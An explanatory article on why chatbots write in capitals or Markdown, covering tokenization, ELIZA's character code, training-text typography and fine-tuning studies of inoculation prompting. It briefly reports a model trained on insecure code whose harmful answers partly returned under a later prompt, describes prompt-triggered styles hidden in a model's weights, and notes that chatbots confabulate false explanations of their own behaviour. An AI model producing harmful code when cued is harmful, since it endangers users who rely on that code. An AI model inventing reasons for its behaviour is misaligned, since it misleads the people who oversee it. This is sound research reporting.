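# Why chatbots write in capitals and other distinctive styles, and whether they can say why

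## What output style is and where in a chatbot it can be set

Chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) have recognisable writing habits. Some write entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase. Many use bullet lists, bold text, emojis, em dashes or the same few words, whatever the question. These habits are part of an answer's surface style, which is how it looks and sounds rather than what it says. A style tic is a feature of surface style that a model uses far more often than the task calls for. Developers can introduce a tic on purpose or by accident, at several points between collecting the training text and running the finished product. Tics introduced at different points may produce answers that look the same.

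A chatbot might answer every question in capital letters and, when a user asks why, say that capitals are easier to read. That reply correctly explains the style only if readability played some part in producing the capitals. For example, the company running the chatbot might have asked for capitals to help users with poor sight, or the people who rated its answers during training might have preferred capitals because they found them legible. If the developer had simply trained the model on a few thousand examples that happened to be in capitals, the explanation would be false, even if every user found capitals easier to read. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot produces text.

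### Tokens

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the tokenizer splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The space before a word is part of the token.

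The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software around it picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that always picking the most likely token tends to give repetitive text, so many systems sample only from the more likely tokens.

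A language model has no equivalent of caps lock. It processes text as tokens, and "HELLO", "Hello" and "hello" are different sequences of tokens. OpenAI gives the example of "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front. Cook, in *The difference between tokens and words*, gives numbers from one encoding, where "world" in the middle of a sentence is token 1917 and "World" at the start of one is token 10343. Nothing in the numbers links the two forms, so the model has to learn the connection from its training text. Tokenizers split rarer strings into pieces. In Cook's example, "Flugelhorn" takes four tokens and "trumpet" takes one. A word in full capitals is rarer than its ordinary form, so it may well be split too. Models also differ in how they split text. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reports that Anthropic changed the tokenizer for its model Claude Opus 4.7, and that by Anthropic's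 own figures the same text can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

An answer in capitals is the result of many separate picks, each of a word's all-capitals form. If a model gave that form a probability of one in a hundred for every word, independently of the other words, a twenty-word answer would come out entirely in capitals with probability 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. In real models the picks are not independent, because every token goes back in as input, and three words in capitals make a fourth much more likely. Still, the calculation is a reason not to attribute a steady habit of writing in capitals to chance. Something has shifted the probabilities, either at the first word or at every word.

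### Markdown and its display

The model produces bold type, headings and lists as text. Most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a set of plain-text marks: a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, two asterisks on either side of a phrase make it bold, and a hyphen or asterisk begins a list item. These marks are tokens, drawn from the same distribution as the words. The app then replaces the marks with formatting. An email program or plain text box that lacks this step shows the marks themselves, so the same answer can look tidy in a chat window and be full of asterisks in an email.

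The arrangement is much older than Markdown. In 1963 and 1964 Jerry Saltzer wrote the program RUNOFF for MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let a few dozen people share one computer from typewriter terminals. Users put control words into their text, each on its own line and beginning with a period, such as ".center". RUNOFF followed the control words without printing them (Saltzer, 1966, *Manuscript typing and editing*), but if users printed the same file from the editor, TYPSET, the control words were printed too. *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* (Van Vleck, 2025), a memoir by a programmer who worked on the system, traces the text formatters of Unix back to RUNOFF.

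So stray asterisks may have nothing to do with the model's training. The model may have used formatting that suits most of its users but that this app failed to convert. You can tell from the raw text whether the model or the app caused the problem.

### The stages at which style can be set

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model, which can only predict the next piece of text. CSET gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "the" after the words "to be or not to". The training procedure computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next (usually the negative logarithm of that probability), and then adjusts the model to make "be" more likely. Similarly, where the training text has "WARNING" but the model gave a higher probability to "Warning", the adjustment makes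 capitals more likely in similar contexts. Pre-training can therefore change which styles a model can produce and how likely each one is in a given setting.

Developers usually then train the model further on example conversations, whose answers it learns to imitate. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, can make the examples' style the model's default for answers in general, as experiments with capitals confirm.

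Preference training makes highly rated answers more likely. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's ratings. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, and then use it to score answers during training. Preference training can strengthen any feature associated with high ratings, including ones nobody meant to reward. CSET describes RLHF as a common way to adjust style as well as content. It also cites a case of later training going wrong. In April 2026, two training processes together left OpenAI's GPT models, in CSET's words, "strangely obsessed with goblins".

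All of this training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that turn the text so far into probabilities, so it affects every conversation. After training, the weights stay the same, but the text that the model continues can be changed to set a style. The operator, the company or person who runs the chatbot, can place a system prompt before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A system prompt can impose or forbid a style across a whole service for as long as it stays in place. CSET mentions a leaked system prompt with an instruction never to talk about goblins, which looks like an attempt to suppress a habit the model had learned in training. Users can also ask for a style during the conversation, or cause one without asking, because the text that the model continues includes their own writing and the chatbot's earlier answers.

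One expression holds all of these places:

p_θ(next token | system prompt, conversation, answer so far)

θ stands for the weights. Pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training change θ, while the operator and the user change what is to the right of the bar. Either θ or the system prompt can make a chatbot write in capitals, and the answers can be identical, so a reader who has only the answers cannot tell which was the cause.

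### ELIZA's capitals

Computer conversation was normally in capitals long before any of these stages existed. ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, ran on CTSS in the mid-1960s. It found a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence by rule. One rule matched sentences with "you" followed later by "me" and put the words between them into the frame "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I ... YOU". *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 article on the program, includes a conversation in which the program's lines are all in capitals and the user's are in ordinary mixed case.

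The terminal is at best part of the reason for the capitals. Many teletypes of the period had no lower-case letters, but Van Vleck recalls that CTSS started with Model 35 Teletypes and then added two IBM typewriter terminals, the 1050 and the 2741. The MIT Computation Center's *Introduction to CTSS Usage* (1967) told people at the IBM terminals to type letters in lower case only, and warned them that the computer's responses would always be in upper case. (This guide was for MIT's other CTSS machine, not the one ELIZA ran on.) Since the IBM terminals could print the user's lower-case letters, they could have printed the computer's responses in lower case too.

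The character code explains more of why ELIZA replied in capitals. CTSS ordinarily stored each character in six bits, which allow 2⁶ = 64 different characters. Capital letters, small letters and the ten digits would use 62 of them and leave two for the space and all the punctuation, so a six-bit code has little room for small letters. In December 2024, Lane, Hay and colleagues got an original version of ELIZA running again on software that imitates the IBM 7094 computer (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). The input "i want a pony" got the reply "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT A PONY". They also typed in a new reply rule in lower case, "hello from" followed by the user's own words, and it came back as "HELLO FROM", because the difference between h and H was lost before the text reached ELIZA.

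Even so, neither the terminals nor the computer ruled out small letters altogether. Saltzer's *CTSS Technical Notes* describes output in words of either six characters of six bits each or three of twelve bits each. TYPSET and RUNOFF, on the same system, used the twelve-bit set, which included both capitals and small letters. ELIZA wrote in capitals because it used the six-bit code, as ordinary CTSS programs did. Using a different code would probably have taken a good deal of extra programming.

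ELIZA had no information about the equipment and conventions that put its replies in capitals. A program on CTSS passed its line of text to the supervisor, the master program that ran the machine, and the supervisor converted the characters for whichever terminal was receiving them. None of the rules that Weizenbaum describes deals with upper or lower case.

### Cause, purpose and stated reason

"Why does it write in capitals?" can mean what caused the style, what purpose it serves, or what reason the program gives. People often confuse these questions, but ELIZA is simple enough that each can be answered separately. The six-bit code caused its capitals. They were useful in Weizenbaum's article, where a note under the conversation explains that the capitalised lines are the machine's. But there is no sign that anyone chose capitals to label the speaker, and their usefulness for that is not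 evidence of where they came from. ELIZA could not give a reason, and a user who asked about the capitals would have got a stock phrase or the question turned round.

A user could easily have given ELIZA an explanation for its capitals, because the code that Lane and colleagues restored lets users add rules during a conversation by typing a line that begins with an asterisk. A rule for the word "capitals" with the reply "CAPITALS ARE EASIER TO READ" would have made ELIZA give a false reason for its style. The reply "MY CHARACTER CODE HAS NO SMALL LETTERS" would have been true. The program would not have checked its character code either way, so whether the reply was right depended on what the person who typed the rule knew. If ELIZA were moved to a machine with both capital and small letters, it would go on giving the same reply.

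A modern chatbot can give a reply that no person typed. If it explains why it writes in capitals, it produces the explanation by next-token prediction, like the rest of its answer, and its training text includes many people explaining why they write as they do. The explanation can be right, most obviously when the system prompt contains an instruction to use capitals, which the model can draw on. It can also be a confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation made up to fit the behaviour without access to what caused it. How reasonable the explanation sounds doesn't help readers tell which it is, because a made-up reason usually sounds reasonable too.

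A person's purpose is sometimes part of what causes a chatbot's style. Suppose a rater gives higher ratings to answers with lists because lists are quick to skim, and those ratings then change the model's weights. "Lists are quick to skim" is then part of the true explanation of why the model writes lists, though the purpose was the rater's. To check a chatbot's claim that it writes in capitals because they are easier to read, we would need to find out whether anyone who chose its examples, rated its answers or wrote its prompt acted on that belief.

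## What the training text teaches about capitals and Markdown

A chatbot's model can first pick up writing habits in pre-training. The training text includes contracts, telegrams, forum arguments and software documentation, and each kind has its own typography. A base model learns to predict the exact tokens that come next, so it has to learn the typography along with the words. A sentence in capitals is a fair guess after the heading of a legal disclaimer, and more capitals are almost certain after "ARRIVING TUESDAY STOP". An angry post that opens with one word in capitals may well contain others, and a README, the file that introduces a software project, often continues with Markdown headings and a list of installation steps.

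### Genre as a conditional probability

One equation covers all of these cases:

p(capitals | opening) = Σ_g p(g | opening) × p(capitals | g, opening)

In this formula, g stands for a kind of document. The first factor is how likely that kind is, given the opening, and the second is how often it continues in capitals. If a model's predictions match the training text well, they will roughly match this sum, even if the model doesn't work out the kind of document as a separate step.

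In an example with invented numbers, 1 document in 100 is a contract, and the heading "Limitation of liability" appears in 20% of contracts and 0.01% of other documents. The next sentence is in capitals 40% of the time in contracts and 1% of the time elsewhere, with or without the heading. Before the model has read anything, the probability of capitals is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.4%. The heading raises the probability that the document is a contract to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.000099), or about 95%, and the probability of capitals to about 38%.

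Some direct evidence suggests that base models match the form of the text they are continuing. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) had base models continue several versions of long passages from books, including one with Markdown headings and one with the headings deleted. In two small models, the expected number of Markdown lines per continuation, based on the models' probabilities, was about 0.2 higher when the passage had Markdown headings. Freeburg calls this result exploratory, and it covers only books.

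### What capitals go with in human text

Many people read capitals online as shouting. The New Republic traces the convention to 1984 discussions on Usenet, a network of newsgroups older than the web, where one user had to explain: "if it's in caps i'm trying to YELL!" Another user, Dave Decot, listed three ways people emphasised words. The most popular was capitals, which made words look "louder", followed by asterisks around a word and then spaces between its letters. Markdown, which John Gruber published in 2004, still uses asterisks for emphasis. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) says Markdown formalised conventions that people already used in plain text.

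The Usenet users popularised an older habit. Meh's *CAPITAL CRIMES, PART 1* traces deliberate shouting in capitals back to 1856, and The New Republic mentions that the city planner Robert Moses responded in furious capitals to a draft of his biography in the 1970s. On a computer, capitals could mean shouting only once people could use small letters instead. Meh's *CAPITAL CRIMES, Part 2* recounts that Decot had worked on capitals-only terminals before he got one with both cases. A contributor to LINGUIST List's *SHOUTING; emphasis?* found a Usenet post from October 1985 that calls needless capitals "screaming" when the keyboard has lower-case letters.

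Much of the text written in capitals doesn't express anger. The US National Weather Service issued its forecasts in capitals until 11 May 2016, according to Macmillan Learning's *The Yelling Case* (2016). Roman emperors used capitals for inscriptions on their monuments, and people still use them to make proclamations and book covers look grand, and to get warnings noticed. Programmers write the names of constants in capitals, as in MAX_SIZE, and often the commands of the database language SQL. Lawyers put some clauses of American contracts in capitals because the law requires those clauses to stand out. A base model can learn all of these uses, and the surrounding text determines which one it continues.

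The capitals in contract clauses don't have their intended effect. *UPPERCASE IS ALL YOU NEED* (Andersson, Baudry and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the joke conference SIGBOVIK, cites a serious 2020 study by Arbel and Toler, which found that capitals did not help people understand contracts and might make them harder for older readers to understand. Capitals are also slower to read in general. In Miles Tinker's 1955 reading tests, they slowed people down by about 14% over twenty minutes. So a chatbot that says it uses capitals because they are easier to read is probably wrong about most readers, whatever caused the capitals.

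### Computers in fiction

Fictional computers often talk in capitals. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), the computer Multivac answers "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". One hypothesis is that chatbots learn to associate machines with capitals from their training text, learn in later training that they are machines, and therefore write as machines do in stories.

Nobody appears to have tested this, and there are two reasons to doubt that it explains much. First, most chatbots say they are AI systems in ordinary mixed case, so any link between being an AI and writing in capitals is usually too weak to matter. Second, real machines also wrote in capitals, so a model could have learned the same link without fiction, from weather bulletins, old computer manuals or ELIZA's published conversation.

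A simple test would be to give a base model the same dialogue with different labels for the second speaker, such as "Computer" and "Librarian", and compare how likely it is to write that speaker's lines in capitals. The labels would need to be in the same letter case, since a label in capitals could itself prompt capitals. If "Computer" made capitals more likely, the test would establish that the model links computers with capitals, but not where the link came from. To find out whether it came from fiction, researchers would have to train two models on texts that differed only in how fictional machines speak.

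### Capitals as tokens

Words in capitals also tend to take more tokens. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, characters) and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, but their all-capitals forms more often stay in pieces because they are rarer.

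In Willison's example, the public tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "The dog eats the apples" into five tokens, one for each word. This tokenizer never puts two words into one token, so "THE DOG EATS THE APPLES" also needs at least five, plus at least one more for each word that has no all-capitals token of its own.

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on prompts in which every word is a single token. But the words that split are mostly the rarer ones, which might be harder for a model anyway. Andersson and colleagues avoided this problem in a small test by using the same words twice. They gave a Gemini model 163 programming tasks, first in normal case and then in capitals. It solved 143 in normal case and 142 in capitals, including five solved only in normal case and four only in capitals. With one attempt per task, that is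 no detectable difference.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when only part of a prompt was in capitals. They took questions with known answers, put the words of the correct answer in capitals and the rest in lower case, and measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attention to the answer rose by about 2 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating case, as in "wRoNg", drew even more attention but lowered accuracy, by as much as 14 points in one Llama model. In text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, accuracy usually changed by less than half a point.

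The capitals pointed at the right answer, so the gain in accuracy shows only that a model can use a typographic hint. Dillitzer and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to pre-training, which is plausible, but all the models they list had also been through later training, so their experiments can't separate the effects of the two. The experiments also changed the letter case of prompts, and a model that responds to capitals in a prompt will not necessarily write in capitals itself.

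### Where the Markdown comes from

Some Markdown gets into the training text because people typed it. GitHub, where programmers share code, uses it for READMEs and discussions. Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and many documentation sites also use it, and Reddit has used it for posts. In *The Last Fingerprint*, published in March 2026, Freeburg describes training collections as dominated by Markdown but concedes that no precise figures were public.

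Freeburg's own census, published that August in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, doesn't support "dominated", at least for web text. It covers thirteen public collections and counts the documents with at least one structural mark, such as a heading mark, a list marker or a horizontal rule. Freeburg measured some of the collections a second time:

| Collection | Main contents | Documents with any mark | Second measurement |
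|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| The Pile | web pages, code, books | 15.1% | none |
| FineWeb | web pages | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| DCLM | web pages | 27.2% | 27.6% |
| FinePDFs | PDFs | 56.5% | 51.6% |
| Dolma 3 (PDF part) | PDFs | 74.0% | 69.3% |

These figures are shares of documents, and Markdown makes up a far smaller share of the text itself. In fifteen narrative books that Freeburg converted to Markdown, the marks made up 0.065% of the tokens. The count excludes bold type and includes some things that aren't Markdown, such as numbered endnotes in an old book. Freeburg also admits that most of the original figures can't be reproduced, because nobody recorded how the samples were drawn.

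Much of the variation comes from the software that turns web pages and PDFs into plain text. C4 kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar punctuation, which removed nearly all headings. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most collections of web text, offers plain-text files without headings or lists, so *SWEb* (2024) built its Scandinavian collection by converting the original pages to Markdown. *AICC* (2025) did the same for a collection of 7.3 trillion tokens. Books3, which included novels and made up 12% of The Pile, came from a script that ran e-books through a standard HTML-to-Markdown converter. A model may therefore have learned to write headings with hash signs partly from books whose authors did not use them.

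Meta made the opposite choice for Llama 3, removing Markdown markers after its developers found Markdown "harmful to the performance" of a model trained mainly on web data. The structure remains, since a heading without its hash sign is still a short line on its own. Freeburg tested five base models on books and found that deleting chapter headings made the prose after them harder to predict. Replacing Markdown headings with bare lines made no measurable difference to how the models used the preceding text.

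The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots don't publish their training text, so nobody outside them can count the Markdown in it. Nobody has measured how much Markdown it takes to give a model a preference for it either, as Freeburg acknowledges about the census. So even if we knew the exact percentage of Markdown in the training text, we couldn't tell how strongly a model leans towards lists.

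### Why the training text does not settle the default

The training text explains how a model can write in capitals or Markdown, but it explains much less about why an assistant would do so in every answer. In the invented example above, even a strong legal cue raised the probability of capitals only to 38%. A question about cooking pasta has no such cue, and nearly all the pages that answer it are in mixed case, so a model that only followed its training text would answer in mixed case too.

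Freeburg's base models behaved this way with Markdown. When they continued plain prose, none added clearly more marks than the original text had, though the estimates were loose enough to allow up to 11 marks per 1,000 tokens. Most of these continuations became repetitive because the models always picked the most likely token, so Freeburg repeated the test on two of the models with random sampling, which gave fluent text. Neither model supplied a new heading at any of the 31 places where Freeburg had deleted a chapter heading. The heading-detection software counted one, but it was actually numbered endnotes. These were small models continuing books, so larger models answering questions might behave differently.

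A base model can also continue a question in many genres. "How do I boil pasta?" might open a forum thread, a recipe page, a school worksheet or a scene in a novel, and each has its own typography. Later training determines an assistant's default style, either by favouring one of these styles or by introducing a new one. Two models with the same pre-training can therefore end up with different habits. In Freeburg's tests, a Llama base model wrote a few em dashes and its tuned version wrote none. The theory that chatbots got their em dashes from old printed books doesn't explain why they favour them, because those books also contain a great many sentences without em dashes.

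## Fine-tuning a model to write in capitals

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model write in capitals by default, and researchers have done this in several experiments. Capitals suit these experiments because a program can count them and a maths answer is equally correct with or without them.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but only on the answers in the example conversations. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula, which for a single example is:

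L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, including any system prompt, and y_t is token number t of the answer. The training software then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) measures how much the loss would change with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this step for each batch of examples.

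Suppose an example answer is "SHE SOLD 24 CLIPS". The model might at first give "SHE" a probability of 0.1% (the probabilities here are invented), for a loss of −ln 0.001, or 6.9. Once "SHE" is in the text, "SOLD" is much more likely, and at a probability of 60% it adds only 0.5. If the model can do the sum, it may give "24" a probability of 95%, which adds 0.05. So nearly all of the loss on these three words comes from starting to write in capitals, and almost none from the arithmetic.

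The corrections follow the same pattern. A model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of the example's token is p − 1, where p is that token's probability, so training pushes up the score of "SHE" with a strength of 0.999 and the score of "24" with a strength of 0.05.

### Why the style comes along with the content

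The loss measures how well the model predicts the exact tokens of each example answer, so the model learns to use capitals even if the developer cares only about the arithmetic. The examples push the model towards different answers, such as "24 CLIPS", but they all push it towards capitals.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model trained on a few thousand examples copies their format and phrasing but doesn't learn why the writer chose that style. If a company chose capitals to help customers with poor sight, its examples would normally contain the capitals and not the reason.

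Changing a model's style may take little data. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a widespread view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities from pre-training and steers the style in which the model uses them. It cites findings that about 1,000 examples can be enough, and that fine-tuning changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens the most. Writing in capitals fits this view because a base model can already do it.

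The training examples don't show how widely the style should apply. If they are all maths problems, "write in capitals" and "write in capitals when the question is about maths" fit them equally well.

### Capitals learned from maths answers

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They started with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the solutions in Spanish, all in capitals, and left the questions in ordinary English. For example, the solution to a problem about a girl selling hair clips began "NATALIA VENDIÓ". An AI judge rated the rewritten solutions for correctness, and the researchers threw out any that scored below 90 out of 100.

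They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then gave it 100 random prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat conversations. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 100 for Spanish and for capitals, and a trait counted as present if it scored above 50. Both traits appeared in replies to prompts that had nothing to do with maths. The paper has a chart of how often this happened in GPT-4.1 but doesn't give the exact numbers.

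So the model learned the broader habit, although the narrower one would have fitted the examples just as well. Tan and colleagues suggest that models generalise broadly by default, possibly because a general habit is a more stable solution, but they don't test that explanation. The examples contained no ordinary-case answers to other questions, so training didn't penalise capitals there.

### Inoculation prompts

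Tan and colleagues then looked for a way to teach a model only one of the two traits without rewriting any answers. They put an inoculation prompt, an instruction to show the unwanted trait, before every training example and left it out after training. When the prompt was "You always speak in Spanish.", GPT-4.1 later replied to the chat prompts in English, often in capitals. When it was "You always capitalize your responses.", the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals. The fine-tuning data contained no answers in capitalised English or in ordinary-case Spanish.

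Asking for Spanish during training leads to less Spanish afterwards, probably because x in the loss formula includes the system prompt. GPT-4.1 could already follow an instruction to speak Spanish, so with the instruction in place it gave the Spanish words a high probability. For those words p − 1 was close to zero, and training changed their probability little. Capitals were still improbable, so most of the correction went into making them more likely. Without the instruction, the model went back to its default of English but kept writing in capitals.

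The researchers checked part of this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and tracked the probabilities of "WATER" and "Agua" during training. With the Spanish inoculation, the log-probability of capitalised English answers quickly rose to nearly zero, which means a probability of nearly 1. The log-probability of ordinary-case Spanish answers soon levelled off. (One of the ten questions asks for the opposite of "yes", which is "no" in both languages, so it can only measure capitals.)

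They also fine-tuned this model on 2,000 examples and printed how often its replies had exactly one of the two traits:

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Ordinary-case Spanish | English in capitals, with "Be concise." | Ordinary-case Spanish, with "Be concise." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| no inoculation | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
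| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The middle two columns are for the test prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", and the last two are for the same prompt followed by "Be concise." The original model scores zero because it has neither trait. The model without inoculation scores close to zero because it usually shows both.

Inoculation worked almost perfectly against capitals but less reliably against Spanish, where adding "Be concise." to the prompt more than doubled the share of replies in capitalised English. With the shorter prompt, 61% of replies had either both traits or neither, and the table doesn't separate those two cases.

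### An unexplained side effect

In GPT-4.1, inoculation against Spanish also weakened the capitals, for reasons that Tan and colleagues call unclear. They report that this didn't happen in Qwen, but they asked for concise answers in those tests. The 35% in the table suggests that under an ordinary prompt the capitals, or the switch back to English, may have been weaker in Qwen too.

Riché and Warncke, two of the paper's co-authors, later proposed a possible explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). They argue that when the same sentence comes before every training example, a model can learn to show all the examples' traits mainly when that sentence is present. The sentence "You always speak in Spanish." could then become a cue for capitals as well as Spanish, and removing it would weaken both.

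They repeated the experiment with Spanish and capitals, and a fixed inoculation prompt did suppress both traits. Varying the wording of the instruction partly restored both the trait they wanted to keep and the one they wanted to suppress. In a related experiment with French and capitals, varying the wording restored the French and left the capitals suppressed.

In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made both traits spread further. This doesn't fit well with the idea that any fixed sentence can become a cue, because an irrelevant sentence should then also have stopped the traits from spreading. Riché and Warncke trained only one model for each condition, so some of the differences could be chance. Their explanation for GPT-4.1's weaker capitals is plausible but unproven.

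### A persona that writes in capitals

A model can be fine-tuned to write in capitals in response to a system prompt that doesn't mention them. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals after the system prompt "You are Alice.", in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in ordinary English after "You are a helpful assistant." A user who read Alice's system prompt would find nothing about capitals, because the link between the name and the style is in the model's weights.

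The researchers then tested whether the names could work as inoculation prompts. They fine-tuned the model again on capitalised Spanish answers, with one of the names before every example. "You are Alice." should have worked like an instruction to use capitals, so that the model would then answer a neutral prompt in ordinary-case Spanish. After training with "You are Bob.", it should have answered in capitalised English.

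Bob worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. Alice had the expected effect, but a weaker one. The average log-probability of ordinary-case Spanish answers rose, then levelled off at about −5. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the model would typically answer "Agua" to the question about H2O about once in 150 attempts (e^−5 ≈ 0.0067).

Averaging log-probabilities can hide large differences between questions. Log-probabilities of −1 and −9 also average −5, but they correspond to probabilities of 37% and 0.01%. So the model may have been fairly likely to give ordinary-case Spanish answers to a few of the ten questions.

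A version of the experiment that used German instead of capitals shows that the name had its effect because of the earlier training. The researchers taught the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob, then trained it on more German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." It still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first round of training, it spoke German as Bob too.

### How suppressed capitals can return

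Inoculation makes a trait less common under ordinary prompts, but the model can still show it. Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a model on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model behaved well by default, but the prompt "You write secure code." brought back some of the harmful answers. The paper's original title used the word "suppress" for inoculation's effect on traits, while the title of the conference version uses "reduce".

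In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem with capitals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on French answers to general requests, with 95% of the answers in capitals and 5% in ordinary case, and scored the results by the share of letters in upper case. They trained one model with an inoculation prompt before every example, and another with that prompt only before the answers in capitals. For the second model, they gave the ordinary-case answers various prompts that didn't ask for capitals, and repeated those answers until they made up a quarter of the training data.

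When test prompts didn't ask for capitals, the model trained with the inoculation prompt before every example used more capitals than the other model. So even a small set of examples without capitals can help confine the habit to the inoculation prompt, if those examples follow other prompts and the model sees them often enough.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what makes a prompt bring capitals back. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights on GSM8K answers in capitals, with separate models for French, German, Italian and Spanish. Every training example included the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." They then tried 20 system prompts on 400 questions from UltraChat.

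One of the prompts was the training instruction. Others discouraged capitals ("Use lowercase only.") or were neutral ("Answer normally."). Most of the rest asked for announcements without mentioning letter case, for example "Write like an emergency alert system." and "Respond as a town crier calling news through the streets."

A reply counted as capitalised if it had at least five alphabetic tokens and at least 80% of them were in upper case. This rule excludes a one-word "YES" but allows a few lower-case slips. The rates in the three papers can't be compared directly because the other two use different measures. For example, a long reply with 60% of its words in capitals would not count here, but would score roughly 0.6 on Dymkiewicz and colleagues' measure.

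Kwon and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how often each prompt would produce capitals. One used hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply, and measured how similar it was to the average state in the inoculated training examples. The other method used a separate model to measure how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

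| Model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did badly because it reflects a prompt's topic more than its instruction. "Do not write in uppercase." shares a topic with the training instruction but means the opposite. The town crier prompt has a different topic but may put the model in a similar state. With only 20 prompts, the negative correlations are too weak to show that less similar prompts work better. Simpler measures, such as the number of shared words, had moderate positive correlations.

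The correlations for hidden states are probably somewhat inflated, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation. They describe the prompts used to choose the layer as held out, which would reduce the problem, but they list only one set of 20. The chosen layers, 27 and 47, are also close to the models' output. By that point a hidden state largely determines the first token of the reply, so the similarity may mostly measure whether the model is about to start in capitals. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only correlational. To test whether the hidden state causes the capitals, researchers would have to change it directly and see whether the replies changed.

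The paper shows the rate of capitals for each prompt only in a plot, so exact figures for the town crier and the emergency alert aren't available. It also reports no test of these prompts on the original models. An untuned model might write some capitals when asked for an emergency alert, because weather warnings and proclamations are often in capitals in the training text. Kwon and colleagues did compare the tuned models with the originals in their experiment on harmful answers.

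Dymkiewicz and colleagues' result is better evidence that capitals can return without a request, because their test prompts were of several unrelated kinds. Together, the experiments support the limited conclusion that a model can learn a style from examples about something else, show little of it under ordinary prompts, and return to it under a prompt that never mentions it. Someone who saw only the final conversation might think the prompt alone caused the capitals, when it had only triggered a style learned in fine-tuning.

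### What this can't tell us about commercial chatbots

The experiments are most relevant to companies that fine-tune a chatbot on their own data. Tan and colleagues used a commercial model and OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If a company fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on old support messages from a system that stored everything in capitals, the chatbot could easily end up writing in capitals about everything, even though no one chose that style.

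It is harder to draw conclusions about general-purpose chatbots from large developers. In the experiments, all or nearly all of the training answers were in capitals, whereas a developer's training examples come from many sources and probably include few such answers. The share of examples seems to matter. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, it replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the training answers that had an unwanted trait under the inoculation prompt, the trait weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced, averaged over six pairs of traits. A few answers in capitals would therefore be more likely to make a chatbot use capitals occasionally than constantly, but none of these papers tested such small shares of capitals.

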